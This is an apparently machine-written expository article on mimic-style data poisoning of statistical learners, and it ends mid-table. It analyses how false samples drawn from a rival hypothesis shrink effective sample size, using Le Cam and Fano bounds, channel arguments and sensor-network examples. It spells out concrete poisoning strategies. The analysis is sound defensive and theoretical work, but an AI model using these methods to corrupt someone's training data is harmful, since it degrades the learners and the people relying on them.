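# Data poisoning by imitation: false samples drawn from the learner's own hypotheses, and the loss of effective sample size

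## The estimation problem and how damage to it is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a statistical or machine-learning procedure learns. In its crudest form, an attacker adds extreme values to a data set. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) gives the standard example, in which a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount the attacker chooses but hardly changes the median.

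Some data poisoning uses false samples that look ordinary. Suppose the data are known to come from one of several candidate distributions, and the learner (any procedure that turns data into an answer) has to work out which. An attacker can draw false samples from one of the wrong candidates. An honest source could easily have produced each false value, so the learner has no outliers to throw away. The false samples make the candidates harder to tell apart, so the learner needs more data to reach the same accuracy. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) analyses an attack of this kind, called a "mimic attack", and considers two uses for it. An intruder could feed traffic into the training data of a network-security system, or a private person could submit made-up activity to an online service so that it cannot work out their income or medical history.

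To quantify the damage from such an attack, we need a measure of how similar two distributions are and a definition of the error that even the best learner cannot avoid.

### A learner with two candidates

The learner sees n independent samples from one distribution and must identify that distribution. The hypothesis class is the set of distributions the learner considers possible. A class of two Gaussians is enough to illustrate nearly all of the problem. Both have variance one, and their means are +h and −h. The learner knows h but not the sign of the mean.

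When h = 0.1, the two bell curves almost coincide, so a single sample is weak evidence of which one produced it. The obvious procedure is to average the samples and answer "+h" when the average is positive. With clean data, the average has standard deviation 1/√n, so the answer is wrong with probability Φ(−h√n), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The learner errs 46% of the time with one sample, 31% with 25, 16% with 100 and about 2% with 400. No other procedure would have a lower error rate on clean data, for a reason explained by the first of the two distances below.

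### Total variation and KL divergence

The total variation distance (TV) between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With densities p and q, it equals ½∫|p − q|. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same value. Two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b are at distance |a − b|. For the two Gaussians, the distance is 2Φ(h) − 1, which is roughly 0.8h when h is small (0.080 at h = 0.1).

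TV determines how well a learner can tell P from Q. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove in *Information Theory* that, for the best possible test, the chance of a wrong answer when P is true plus the chance of a wrong answer when Q is true is exactly 1 − TV. Blind guessing gives a sum of 1, and the best test on one sample from the Gaussian pair gives 0.92. The quantity 1 − TV is also the area that lies under both density curves, so "overlap" is a fair name for it.

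KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, is an average log-likelihood ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ log( p(X) / q(X) ) ]

Here X comes from P, and the ratio compares how probable its value is under P and under Q. For two coins with chances of heads p and q, the KL is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For two unit-variance Gaussians it is half the squared distance between the means, which is 2h² for the pair at ±h. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The Gaussian pair at h = 0.1 has a KL of 0.020 nats, which happens to be almost the same as the KL of a coin with a 60% chance of heads from a fair coin.

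Unlike TV, KL depends on the order of its arguments, although for those two coins the change is only from 0.0201 to 0.0204. KL is also infinite whenever P can produce values that are impossible under Q, which TV never is. Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, give the example of the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [δ, 1 + δ]. The two are only δ apart in TV, but their KL is infinite however small δ is.

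Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

For the coins, this upper bound on TV is 0.1003 and the true value is 0.1, so the bound is nearly tight. For the Gaussians, the bound is 0.100 and the true value is 0.080. Polyanskiy and Wu use nearly fair coins to show that the constant is the best possible. No general inequality bounds KL in terms of TV, as the shifted uniform distributions show. An attacker needs the direction that does hold, because a small KL guarantees that two candidates look alike.

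### From one sample to many

TV has a clearer meaning than KL, but KL adds up over independent samples. Their likelihoods multiply, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So the KL between two n-sample data sets is n times the KL for one sample, or 2nh² for the Gaussian pair.

TV cannot add up like this because it never exceeds 1, whereas a hundred samples at 0.080 each would sum to 8. For a fixed pair of distinct distributions, the n-sample TV approaches 1, with a gap that shrinks exponentially in n. Polyanskiy and Wu remark that the n-sample TV is typically difficult to compute. The Gaussian pair is an exception because the average of the samples contains all the relevant information, and its n-sample TV is 2Φ(h√n) − 1.

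The usual route is therefore to compute KL for one sample, multiply by n, and only then convert to TV. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) lists two ceilings for that last step: √(n·KL/2), which is Pinsker again, and √(1 − exp(−n·KL)), which goes by the name of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. Pinsker is tighter up to a total KL of about 1.594 nats and looser after that, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). For the Gaussian pair at h = 0.1 the numbers are:

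| Samples n | Total KL (nats) | Exact TV | Pinsker ceiling | Bretagnolle–Huber ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.683 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.954 | 2.000 | 0.9998 |

From n = 100 on, the Pinsker column is useless, since everyone knows that TV is at most 1.

### The error that no learner can avoid

Any learner can look brilliant on one candidate by always naming it. Statisticians get around this by scoring a learner on the candidate where it does worst. The minimax risk is the best such score that any learner can get:

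R = inf over T of sup over θ of E_θ[ L(θ, T) ]

T is the learner's answer, θ the true candidate and L the loss. Finding R takes two proofs. One gives an upper bound by exhibiting a learner whose expected loss is at most a given value for every θ. The other gives a lower bound by showing that every learner has an expected loss of at least a given value for some θ. Polyanskiy and Wu show that, under squared error, both bounds equal exactly 1/n for a unit-variance Gaussian whose mean could be any real number.

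Le Cam's two-point method produces a lower bound from just two candidates, θ₀ and θ₁. Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, starts from a separation condition: whatever answer a the learner gives, L(θ₀, a) + L(θ₁, a) is at least Δ. In words, no single answer is good for both candidates. The rest is short. The worst-case loss is at least the average of the losses under the two candidates, which is

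½ ∫ [ L(θ₀, T(x)) p₀(x) + L(θ₁, T(x)) p₁(x) ] dx

where x is the whole data set. Now replace both densities by whichever is smaller at x. The integral can only go down. The bracket has become the smaller density times the sum of the two losses, and that sum is at least Δ. What remains is ½Δ times the area under both curves, and that area is the overlap:

R ≥ (Δ/2) · (1 − TV(P₀ⁿ, P₁ⁿ))

Here P₀ⁿ and P₁ⁿ are the distributions of the full n-sample data set. The factor Δ is the loss from confusing the candidates, and the overlap measures how much confusion is unavoidable.

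For the Gaussian pair, with a loss of 1 for the wrong sign, Δ = 1 and the bound is ½(1 − TV), which equals Φ(−h√n). The averaging learner errs with exactly this probability under either sign, so no learner has a lower worst-case error probability.

When the mean could be any real number and the loss is squared error, the prover can choose h freely. The separation is Δ = 2h². A tiny h makes confusion near certain but the resulting loss very small, while a large h makes confusion rare but the loss large. The best compromise is h ≈ 1.2/√n, which gives a lower bound of about 0.33/n, in line with Han's constant. The true value is 1/n, so the bound is too low by a factor of about three but has the right dependence on n, which is a good result for this method.

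Inserting Pinsker's inequality gives the version that people mostly use:

R ≥ (Δ/2) · (1 − √(n·KL/2))

*A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications* (Xu, Bello and Honorio, 2020) extends Le Cam's argument to a learner who sees poisoned data but must still estimate the parameters of the clean distribution. The error from confusing two hypotheses is unchanged, because it depends on the true parameters. The bound now uses the overlap between the poisoned distributions, and the attacker affects it only by making that overlap as large as the rules allow.

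### Many candidates at once

Lower bounds that compare only two points are often too weak. For a Gaussian mean in d dimensions, the minimax squared error is d/n, but Polyanskiy and Wu show that the best two-point bound is the same as in one dimension, so it misses the factor d.

Fano's inequality deals with many candidates together. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest tool for proving limits that hold for every algorithm, and arguably still the most versatile. Take M candidates, any two of them at least 2δ apart, and let the true one, V, be a uniformly random choice among them. If Z is the data and the loss is the distance between the estimate and the truth, then

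R ≥ δ · [ 1 − ( I(Z; V) + log 2 ) / log M ]

The bracketed term is a lower bound on the probability of picking the wrong candidate. Log M is the learner's uncertainty before any data arrive, and the mutual information I(Z; V) is the average amount by which the data reduce it. The log 2 term is a constant equal to one bit. It has little effect when M is large, but makes the bound empty when M = 2. The factor δ appears because an estimate within δ of the truth would have identified the right candidate, so a wrong pick means an error of at least δ.

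Mutual information is awkward to compute directly, so Balakrishnan and Tong bound it from above by the KL divergence between data sets, averaged over all pairs of candidates. For independent samples, this bound is n times the average one-sample KL divergence.

A hypothetical example shows how considering many candidates instead of two raises the lower bound on error. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions, each with unit variance in every coordinate and a mean of 0.141 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere. Any two means are then 0.2 apart, the same distance as between +0.1 and −0.1. With 100 samples, a learner choosing between two of the candidates would err 16% of the time. When the learner must choose among all 1,024, the samples provide at most 2 nats of information about which is correct, while the initial uncertainty is log 1024 = 6.93 nats. Fano's bound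 then puts the error probability at 61% or more.

### Effective sample size

In the KL forms of both bounds, the sample size never appears alone. It always comes multiplied by a KL. Suppose contamination lowers the one-sample KL between the distributions that the learner actually sees. The bounds then move just as they would if the data were clean and n were smaller. This suggests a measure of damage. The effective sample size is the number of clean samples that would allow the same accuracy as the contaminated data set, and the bounds give the estimate

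n_eff = n · KL(contaminated) / KL(clean)

The contamination rate ε is the share of the training data that is false. The natural benchmark is an attacker who only blanks out a random share ε of the samples, where the learner can see which ones are blank. Each sample is then informative with probability 1 − ε, so the KL is multiplied by 1 − ε and n_eff = (1 − ε)n. A thousand samples with 10% blanked out are worth 900. An attack is interesting only if it pushes n_eff below this benchmark. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) uses the same measure and shows that an attacker who corrupts k of N samples can leave a problem at least as hard as one with N − 2k clean samples, which would be 800 here.

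Beatson and colleagues find the effective sample size in much the same way, by comparing the bound under attack with the standard bound and identifying what replaces n. They use an upper bound on the contaminated KL divergence because the exact value is rarely available.

An effective sample size derived from a lower bound is an upper limit on what the data are still worth, so the real loss could be larger. The lower bound applies to every learner, but it does not show that any learner reaches it. If an attack cuts the effective sample size from 1,000 to 300 by this method, no learner can do much better than it would with 300 clean samples, up to a constant factor, but the best known learner might do as badly as it would with 100. Beatson and colleagues concede that their lower bounds may not be tight, and they leave the search for optimal learners to others.

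The measure is also less appealing when contamination leaves an error floor, an error that remains however much data the learner collects. Effective sample size then levels off while n keeps growing. If the attacker makes two candidates produce identical data, the KL divergence between them is zero, and so is n_eff for telling them apart, however large n is.

### What attackers may do and what each side knows

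Results about poisoning differ a great deal in what they allow the attacker, and most apparent contradictions between them come from this.

An attacker who can only add samples leaves every honest sample in place, while one who can replace samples may look for the most informative honest ones and remove them. Kamath describes a strong version of the replacing attacker, who inspects all n samples and then swaps any εn of them for anything. This version also covers samples drawn from a distribution within TV distance ε of the clean one. Xu and colleagues define their attack directly in terms of such distributions, with a budget measured in TV distance.

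Attackers also differ in where they can draw false samples from. In a mimic attack, the samples must come from the learner's own hypothesis class, while in Huber contamination they can come from any distribution. With the same contamination rate and knowledge, the mimic attacker is weaker, because the Huber attacker can carry out any mimic attack. Any harm shown to be possible under mimic attacks is therefore also possible under Huber contamination, but a guarantee proved for mimic attacks may not hold once arbitrary samples are allowed.

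Then there is the question of knowledge. Most of these terms follow Beatson and colleagues; the adaptive attacker is from Kamath.

- A blind attacker knows the hypothesis class, but not the true distribution, the data or the learner's algorithm.
- An informed attacker knows the true distribution, though not the particular samples that came from it.
- An adaptive attacker sees the samples before deciding what to do with them.
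- An informed learner knows the contamination rate and the exact distribution of the false samples, but not which samples are false.
- A blind learner knows the contamination rate and a family that contains the false distribution, but not which member of it the attacker used.

All of these learners know ε. Kamath reports that in most cases it matters little whether they do. One exception is when the learner knows neither ε nor the covariance of the clean data.

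The minimax risk depends on what the learner knows. For an informed learner, the false distribution is fixed and the worst case is taken over the true parameter alone. For a blind learner, Beatson and colleagues take the worst case over pairs of a true parameter and a false distribution, while the loss still depends only on the true parameter. Each candidate parameter in Le Cam's bound can therefore have its own false distribution. The candidates +h and −h may be easy to separate when both come with the same false samples, but much harder when their false samples differ in a way that makes the two mixtures more alike.

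## False samples drawn from a rival hypothesis

In a mimic attack, the false samples come from a rival hypothesis, which is a member of the hypothesis class other than the true one. Take two members, F₁ and F₂, with densities f₁ and f₂. When F₁ is true the attacker draws from F₂, and when F₂ is true the attacker draws from F₁. At contamination rate ε, the learner's samples come from one of two mixtures:

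P₁ = (1 − ε)F₁ + εF₂ (when F₁ is true)

P₂ = (1 − ε)F₂ + εF₁ (when F₂ is true)

Both mixtures combine F₁ and F₂ and differ only in the proportions. At ε = 0.3, the learner has to tell a 70:30 mix of F₁ and F₂ from a 30:70 mix. Filtering out samples typical of F₂ would not help, because if F₂ were the truth, most of the discarded samples would be honest.

According to Beatson and colleagues, earlier work on poisoning usually assumed an attacker who either knows the learner's algorithm along with the training data or its distribution, or can query the learner repeatedly. The mimic attacker knows only the hypothesis class. It must therefore pick a wrong candidate reliably without knowing the right one, and the difficulty of doing so is easier to judge once the size of the damage is clear.

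### The distance between the two mixtures

Subtracting one density from the other gives

p₁ − p₂ = (1 − 2ε)(f₁ − f₂)

TV is half the integral of the absolute difference, so for any ε up to one half

TV(P₁, P₂) = (1 − 2ε) · TV(F₁, F₂)

With 10% false data, the distance falls to 80% of its clean value. With 30% it falls to 40%, and with 45% it falls to 10%. For the Gaussian pair with means ±0.1, the clean distance is 0.080, and the three reduced distances are 0.064, 0.032 and 0.008.

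The factor is 1 − 2ε, and not 1 − ε, because each false sample also cancels an honest one. To see this, write M for an even mix of F₁ and F₂ and rearrange the mixtures:

P₁ = (1 − 2ε)F₁ + 2εM

P₂ = (1 − 2ε)F₂ + 2εM

A share 2ε of the data has the distribution M whichever candidate is true, so it contains no evidence about which one is. Half of these samples are false and half are honest. If the learner could identify them, it could discard them and keep (1 − 2ε)n clean samples, the same count as the N − 2k clean samples in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*. Because it can't, it has to find the signal from the clean samples in the noise of all n, which multiplies the effective sample size by a second factor of 1 − 2ε.

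At ε = ½ only M, the even mix of F₁ and F₂, is left, whichever candidate is true. A learner may discover that the data are this mix, but cannot tell which candidate is true, even with infinite data. Beatson and colleagues include this as a lemma and describe it as the impossibility of learning "beyond permutation". Their lemma also covers rates above one half. If all the false data came from the rival at those rates, the true candidate would be in the minority, and a learner who knew ε could pick the less common one. So the attacker draws only enough false data from the rival to match the share of genuine data, and draws the rest from a source that is the same under both candidates.

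### The published bound

The TV formula is exact but covers only one sample. To get to n samples, Beatson and colleagues bound the KL divergence. They write α for the clean share. With ε in its place, the first part of their theorem is

KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁) ≤ ((1 − 2ε)² / ε) · TV(F₁, F₂)

The left side is the symmetrised KL, the sum of the divergences in the two directions.

TV alone does not bound KL, as the shifted uniform distributions showed. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) derives bounds on KL from TV when the log-likelihood ratio is bounded above. The swap guarantees this condition, because whatever f₁ and f₂ are, neither p₁ nor p₂ can exceed (1 − ε)/ε times the other at any value. A single sample can therefore multiply the learner's odds by at most 9 when ε = 0.1, 2.3 when ε = 0.3 and 1.2 when ε = 0.45. This limit applies even to values that only one candidate can produce,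 which would settle the matter on clean data.

The bound now takes two steps. The symmetrised KL is the integral of (p₁ − p₂) · log(p₁/p₂), and the logarithm is never larger in size than log((1 − ε)/ε), so

KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁) ≤ 2(1 − 2ε) · log((1 − ε)/ε) · TV(F₁, F₂)

Then log y ≤ y − 1 bounds the logarithm by (1 − 2ε)/ε, which gives twice the published expression. The factor of 2 comes from the ½ in the definition of TV, so the published theorem is correct only if TV is defined without the ½.

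The exponents are a more serious problem. The argument gives a bound that is linear in TV, and the theorem states it that way, but then adds a second inequality in which 4(1 − ε)⁴/ε multiplies TV squared. That inequality cannot follow when the candidates are close, since 0.01 squared is a hundred times smaller than 0.01. The corollary, which uses the result in Le Cam's method, has (1 − 2ε)²/ε times TV squared. Slides from 2017 on the work of Beatson and colleagues have the square in both places, which removes the inconsistency but makes the first inequality false for some pairs of candidates.

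The shifted uniforms, on [0, 1] and [t, 1 + t], are such a pair, with a TV of t. They share a mass of 1 − t and put the rest on two separate strips of width t. The shared part contributes nothing to the symmetrised KL after the swap. On each strip the densities differ by 1 − 2ε and the log-ratio is at its limit, so the total is exactly 2(1 − 2ε) · log((1 − ε)/ε) · t. This is linear in t, and no multiple of t² can stay above it as t shrinks. With t = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, the true value is 0.0068. The squared version of the bound claims at most 0.00005, and even the looser expression at the end of the theorem claims at most 0.0003. (The theorem requires that each candidate can produce whatever the other can. Giving each one a minute probability on the other's strip satisfies this and barely changes the numbers.)

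From the squared form, Beatson and colleagues read off an effective sample size of

n_eff = n(1 − 2ε)² / ε

This formula is a poor measure of damage at low contamination rates. One of the conference reviewers of Beatson and colleagues noticed that with 10% false data it multiplies the effective sample size by 6.4, and wondered whether this was a typo or a sign of a deeper problem in the proof. False data cannot make a data set better. The formula gives this result because 1/ε grows without limit as ε shrinks, which makes the upper bound on the KL divergence too loose to be informative. The formula falls below n only when ε exceeds ¼, and the published paper limits its claim for the mimic attack to that range. The blanking benchmark, (1 − ε)n, is a stricter comparison, and the formula falls below it only when ε exceeds about 0.276.

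As stated, the theorem does not cover an attacker who controls a tenth or a fifth of the data. This gap is a weakness of the proof, since the swap does damage at every rate above zero.

### The swap as a noisy channel

Describing the data differently gives a cleaner bound. Let V be the label of the true candidate, 1 or 2. Each sample can be generated by copying V, flipping the copy with probability ε, and drawing from the candidate with the resulting label. The sample then has distribution P₁ if V = 1 and P₂ if V = 2, so the attack is equivalent to sending V through a noisy channel separately for each sample before drawing it.

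Information theorists call this line a binary symmetric channel, which inverts a bit with probability ε and otherwise transmits it correctly. In classification, an attacker who flips class labels at random applies the same channel to the labels in the data. By the ordinary data-processing inequality, no processing of a signal can add information about its source. A strong data-processing inequality also gives a minimum for how much of that information a particular noisy channel must destroy. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey such results in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. For the binary symmetric channel, at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the mutual information can survive, a constant that dates to Ahlswede and Gács (1976). The corresponding fraction for TV is 1 − 2ε, which agrees with the formula above.

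The inequality is usually stated with the noise at the end of the chain, but here the noise comes before the sampling. Polyanskiy and Wu show in their textbook that the binary symmetric channel has the same constant in this order. When the two candidates are equally likely beforehand, this holds because the channel is the same in reverse, so the chain can be read from either end. A contaminated sample therefore gives at most (1 − 2ε)² times as much information about the true candidate as a clean one. For the Gaussian pair at ±0.1, a clean sample gives about 0.005 nats, and a contaminated one at ε = 0.3 gives about 0.0008.

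The same factor holds for the symmetrised KL, and this version has a short direct proof. At each value x, write m for the average of the two clean densities and u for their relative difference, so that f₁ = m(1 + u) and f₂ = m(1 − u). The swap leaves m alone, because p₁ + p₂ = f₁ + f₂, and replaces u by (1 − 2ε)u. In these terms the symmetrised KL of the clean candidates is the integral of

4m(u² + u⁴/3 + u⁶/5 + …)

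After the swap, the u² term shrinks by (1 − 2ε)² and every later term shrinks by more. Hence

KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁) ≤ (1 − 2ε)² · [ KL(F₁‖F₂) + KL(F₂‖F₁) ]

When the candidates are close together, u is small nearly everywhere, so the first term dominates and the inequality is almost an equality. The loss is greater when they are far apart. For some lopsided pairs, the KL divergence in one direction can slightly exceed (1 − 2ε)² times its clean value, so the symmetrised form is the safe one to use.

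Write J for the clean symmetrised KL in the brackets. It adds up over samples just as KL does, and the smaller of the two directions is at most half the sum. Putting this into Pinsker's inequality and then into Le Cam's bound gives

R ≥ (Δ/2) · (1 − ½ · √( (1 − 2ε)²n · J ))

Here R is again the minimax risk and Δ the loss from confusing the candidates. The number of samples enters only through (1 − 2ε)²n, which is the effective sample size. It never exceeds n, and it is below the blanking benchmark (1 − ε)n for every ε between zero and one half. It is also at most half the published figure, n(1 − 2ε)²/ε, because 1/ε is at least 2 in this range. The published figure is therefore a valid upper limit on the effective sample size, even though the squared bound behind it fails for some pairs.

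For a data set of 10,000 samples:

| Contamination rate ε | Samples blanked out, (1 − ε)n | Published formula, n(1 − 2ε)²/ε | Channel bound, (1 − 2ε)²n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.3 | 7,000 | 5,333 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 0.45 | 5,500 | 222 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

At low rates, each percentage point of false data reduces the effective sample size by about four percentage points, since (1 − 2ε)² is roughly 1 − 4ε. This is four times the reduction from blanking the same share of samples. At ε = 0.45, the data set still contains 5,500 honest samples, but together with the false ones they provide no more information than 100 honest samples would alone.

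A similar result holds in local differential privacy, where each person adds noise to their own data before sharing it, and a privacy parameter limits how much any single report can reveal. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) shows that when this parameter is below 1, the effective sample size drops from n to at most n times the square of the parameter. Beatson and colleagues adapted their analysis from this work. In the swap, the privacy parameter corresponds to log((1 − ε)/ε), the limit on the log-ratio of a single sample. At ε = 0.45 this is 0.20, so the privacy bound multiplies n by 0.04, while the channel bound multiplies it by 0.01. Near ε = 1/2, the loss has the same shape under both bounds, which differ by a factor of about four.

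### Whether a learner can reach the bound

A lower bound on error might be too pessimistic about the attacker's power or too optimistic about the learner's. For two candidates there is little room for either, which the squared Hellinger distance makes visible:

H²(P, Q) = ∫ (√p − √q)²

In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) define the sample complexity of a test as the number of samples needed to bring the sum of its two error probabilities below a constant such as 1/10. For two fully specified distributions, this number is of order 1/H², meaning that some test succeeds with a constant multiple of 1/H² samples and no test succeeds with far fewer.

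After the swap, H² is at most (1 − 2ε)² times its clean value and at least half of that. Both limits follow from substituting (1 − 2ε)u for u, because the integrand of H² lies between mu² and 2mu². So, up to constant factors, a learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples. The rule also holds for the shifted uniforms, for which comparing KLs would be meaningless because their clean KL is infinite. At ε = 0.3, their H² drops to 0.084 of its clean value, between the limits of 0.08 and 0.16.

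The learner achieves this by adding up log(p₁/p₂) over the samples and choosing the candidate that the total favours. No term can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε) in size, so a few extreme samples cannot decide the outcome. Vallinayagam and colleagues describe a similar method, due to Huber, for use against attackers who can choose any distribution. It cuts off the log-likelihood ratio at an upper and a lower threshold, so that extreme samples count for less. In the swap, the log-likelihood ratio is already limited in a similar but smoother way, without added thresholds.

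The test requires a value of ε, but it remains valid if the learner overestimates ε. If the attacker corrupts less of the data than the learner assumed, the mixture contains a larger share of genuine samples and errors become rarer, though the learner collects more data than it needed.

### The Gaussian pair under attack

The pair with means +0.1 and −0.1 illustrates how many more samples the learner needs under attack. With 400 clean samples, the expected average is two standard errors from zero and the error rate is about 2%. Suppose the learner wants the same margin under attack.

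Under the swap with ε = 0.3, the mean of the data falls from 0.1 to 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04, while the variance rises by less than 1%. For the mean to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error must now be 0.02, which requires about 2,500 samples. At ε = 0.45 the mean is 0.01, so the standard error must be 0.005 and the learner needs about 40,000 samples. About 22,000 of those are honest, although 400 honest samples would have been enough on their own.

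This also explains the square in (1 − 2ε)². Contamination shrinks the signal by a factor of 1 − 2ε while the noise stays the same, so a learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data to detect the signal as reliably.

A learner who does not know about the attack and stops at 400 samples will name the wrong sign 21% of the time at ε = 0.3, and 42% of the time at ε = 0.45, while believing the error rate is 2%. The data would not look suspicious, because two unit-variance Gaussians whose means are 0.2 apart merge into a single hump. At ε = 0.3, the mixture is nearly identical to a Gaussian with mean 0.04 and variance 1.008. If the mean could be any real number, a learner would find nothing odd and would conclude that it is 0.04.

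### Attackers who do not know the truth

This argument assumes that the false samples come from the wrong candidate, but a blind attacker does not know which candidate is wrong. Beatson and colleagues avoid this problem because their worst case for a blind learner includes both harmful pairs, F₁ with false samples from F₂ and the reverse. Their theorem shows that no procedure has a low error against every pair, but it does not show that a blind attacker will produce a harmful one. An attacker who guesses wrong draws the "false" samples from the true distribution and so gives the learner clean data.

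Even so, guessing is quite effective. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin once to choose a candidate, then draws every false sample from it. Half the time the coin selects the wrong candidate and the learner faces the full swap, so the learner's average error is at least half the lowest error achievable against the swap. In the Gaussian example with 400 samples and ε = 0.3, the averaging learner errs 21% of the time when the coin selects the wrong candidate and 2% of the time otherwise. The average is about 12%, five times the clean rate.

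The attacker has to make one choice for the whole data set. If the attacker tossed a new coin for each false sample, the false samples would come from the even mix M under both candidates. TV would then fall only to 1 − ε times its clean value, as it does for any single source that the learner knows, such as the uniform attack that Beatson and colleagues also study.

In some of the situations that motivate this work, the attacker knows the truth. A person who wants to hide their income from an online service, for example, knows the true figure and can pick a rival one and use it consistently. Beatson and colleagues leave a full treatment of informed attackers to later work, but the case of two candidates needs no further theory, because an attacker who knows which one is true can easily draw samples from the other.

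An attacker who intercepts honest samples can also make the swap without knowing the truth. With the Gaussian pair, the attacker only needs to flip the sign of each measurement, because the negative of a sample from one candidate has the distribution of the other. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) analyse this kind of attack on sensor networks in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*. Each sensor decides whether a signal is present and sends one bit to a fusion centre, which combines the bits into a verdict. An attacker controls a share of the sensors, and each compromised sensor may invert its own decision with some probability, using only its own observation.

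When fewer than half the sensors are compromised, the attacker does the most damage by inverting all of their decisions. In one example from Kailkhura and colleagues, sensors report a signal 60% of the time when there is one and 40% of the time when there is none, and 40% of the sensors are compromised. Because the two error rates are equal, an inverted report has exactly the distribution of an honest report under the other hypothesis, so this is the swap with ε = 0.4. The reports now indicate a signal 52% of the time when there is one and 48% when there is none. Kailkhura and colleagues measure damage by Chernoff information, the rate at which the best detector's error probability shrinks with each additional sensor. Here it drops from 0.0204 to 0.0008, so the network needs about 25 times as many sensors for the same reliability, consistent with (1 − 2ε)² = 0.04. If the attacker inverts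 the decisions of half the sensors, the reports contain no information, and the fusion centre can do no better than rely on the prior probability of a signal.

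## False samples from a source the learner knows

The swap does so much damage because the false samples depend on the truth, so that each candidate comes with false evidence for the other. An attacker who draws every false sample from one fixed distribution G loses this advantage if the learner knows G. This informed learner has to choose between

P₁ = (1 − ε)F₁ + εG

P₂ = (1 − ε)F₂ + εG

When a fraction ε of the samples comes from a known source G, subtracting one candidate's contaminated density from another's cancels G, so the total variation distance between them falls only to 1 − ε times its clean value. With enough data, the learner can identify the true candidate even when 90% of the samples are false, whereas a mimic attack can make identification impossible at 50%.

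If the clean data have mean θ and G has mean μ, the contaminated data have mean (1 − ε)θ + εμ, so the learner can estimate θ by subtracting εμ from the sample average and dividing by 1 − ε. For data with finitely many possible values, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, extend this idea to any loss function. With a known source, the corrected loss of a sample is its ordinary loss minus ε times the average loss under G, all divided by 1 − ε. Averaged over contaminated data, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss averaged over clean data, so the learner can minimise it as usual. The correction adds random error, because dividing by 1 − ε magnifies every fluctuation.

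### How much a known source costs

In the mildest case, G produces only values that no candidate could produce. This is equivalent to blanking out the false samples, and it leaves an effective sample size of (1 − ε)n. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a general lower bound on error in which a corruption multiplies n by a coefficient. For a known source this coefficient is 1 − ε, so no choice of G leaves the learner with a larger effective sample size.

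Now let G be M, the even mix of the two candidates. Honest and false samples then look much the same. In the notation used for the swap, the average density m is unchanged and the relative difference u shrinks to (1 − ε)u. The effective sample size is therefore at most (1 − ε)²n, and it is near this bound when the candidates are close together. For the Gaussian pair at ±0.1 and ε = 0.3, the learner needs about 816 samples to match 400 clean ones, compared with 2,500 under the swap.

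One formula covers both cases. Let K be the largest value of m/g at any point where the candidates differ, where g is the density of G. The average density of the contaminated data is (1 − ε)m + εg, which at those points is at least m(1 − ε + ε/K). Putting this into the series for the symmetrised KL gives

n_eff ≤ n · (1 − ε)² / (1 − ε + ε/K)

When G avoids those points altogether, K is infinite and the limit is (1 − ε)n. When G = M, K is 1 and the limit is (1 − ε)²n. If the attacker concentrates the false samples where the candidates differ, K can be below 1, which lowers the limit further.

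Suppose the data lie between 0 and 1, and the two candidate distributions are uniform except on two short intervals, A and B, each 0.01 wide. F₁ has density 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B, and F₂ has the reverse. Among 10,000 clean samples from F₁, the learner expects 150 in A and 50 in B, which is enough to identify F₁. If 10% of the samples are false and are split equally between A and B, the expected counts become 635 and 545. The expected gap falls only from 100 to 90, but its typical random fluctuation grows from 14 to 34. The 10,000 samples are now only as informative as about 1,250 clean ones, even though the learner knows exactly where the false samples came from. At the same contamination rate, the swap would leave the equivalent of about 6,400 clean samples.

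So an attack can still do serious damage when the learner knows the source. When only rare values distinguish the candidates, a few false samples at those values can outnumber the real ones. The attacker only needs to know where the candidates differ, not which one is true. The Gaussian pair is less vulnerable because its evidence is spread over many values. At ε = 0.3, the most harmful known source puts its samples in the tails and leaves an effective sample size of about 0.35n, compared with 0.49n for the even mix.

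### The uniform attack

Beatson and colleagues study an attacker who spreads the false samples evenly over the whole data space, which must be bounded. Their theorem, with ε in place of their clean share, is

KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁) ≤ ((1 − ε)² / ε) · Vol · TV(F₁, F₂)²

Vol is the volume of the data space, which for a single number is the length of its range. From this they read off an effective sample size of at most n · Vol · (1 − ε)²/ε. With Vol = 1 and 10,000 samples, the three formulas compare as follows:

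| Contamination rate ε | Recognisable false samples, (1 − ε)n | Even mix of the candidates, (1 − ε)²n | Published uniform bound, n(1 − ε)²/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 8,100 | 81,000 |
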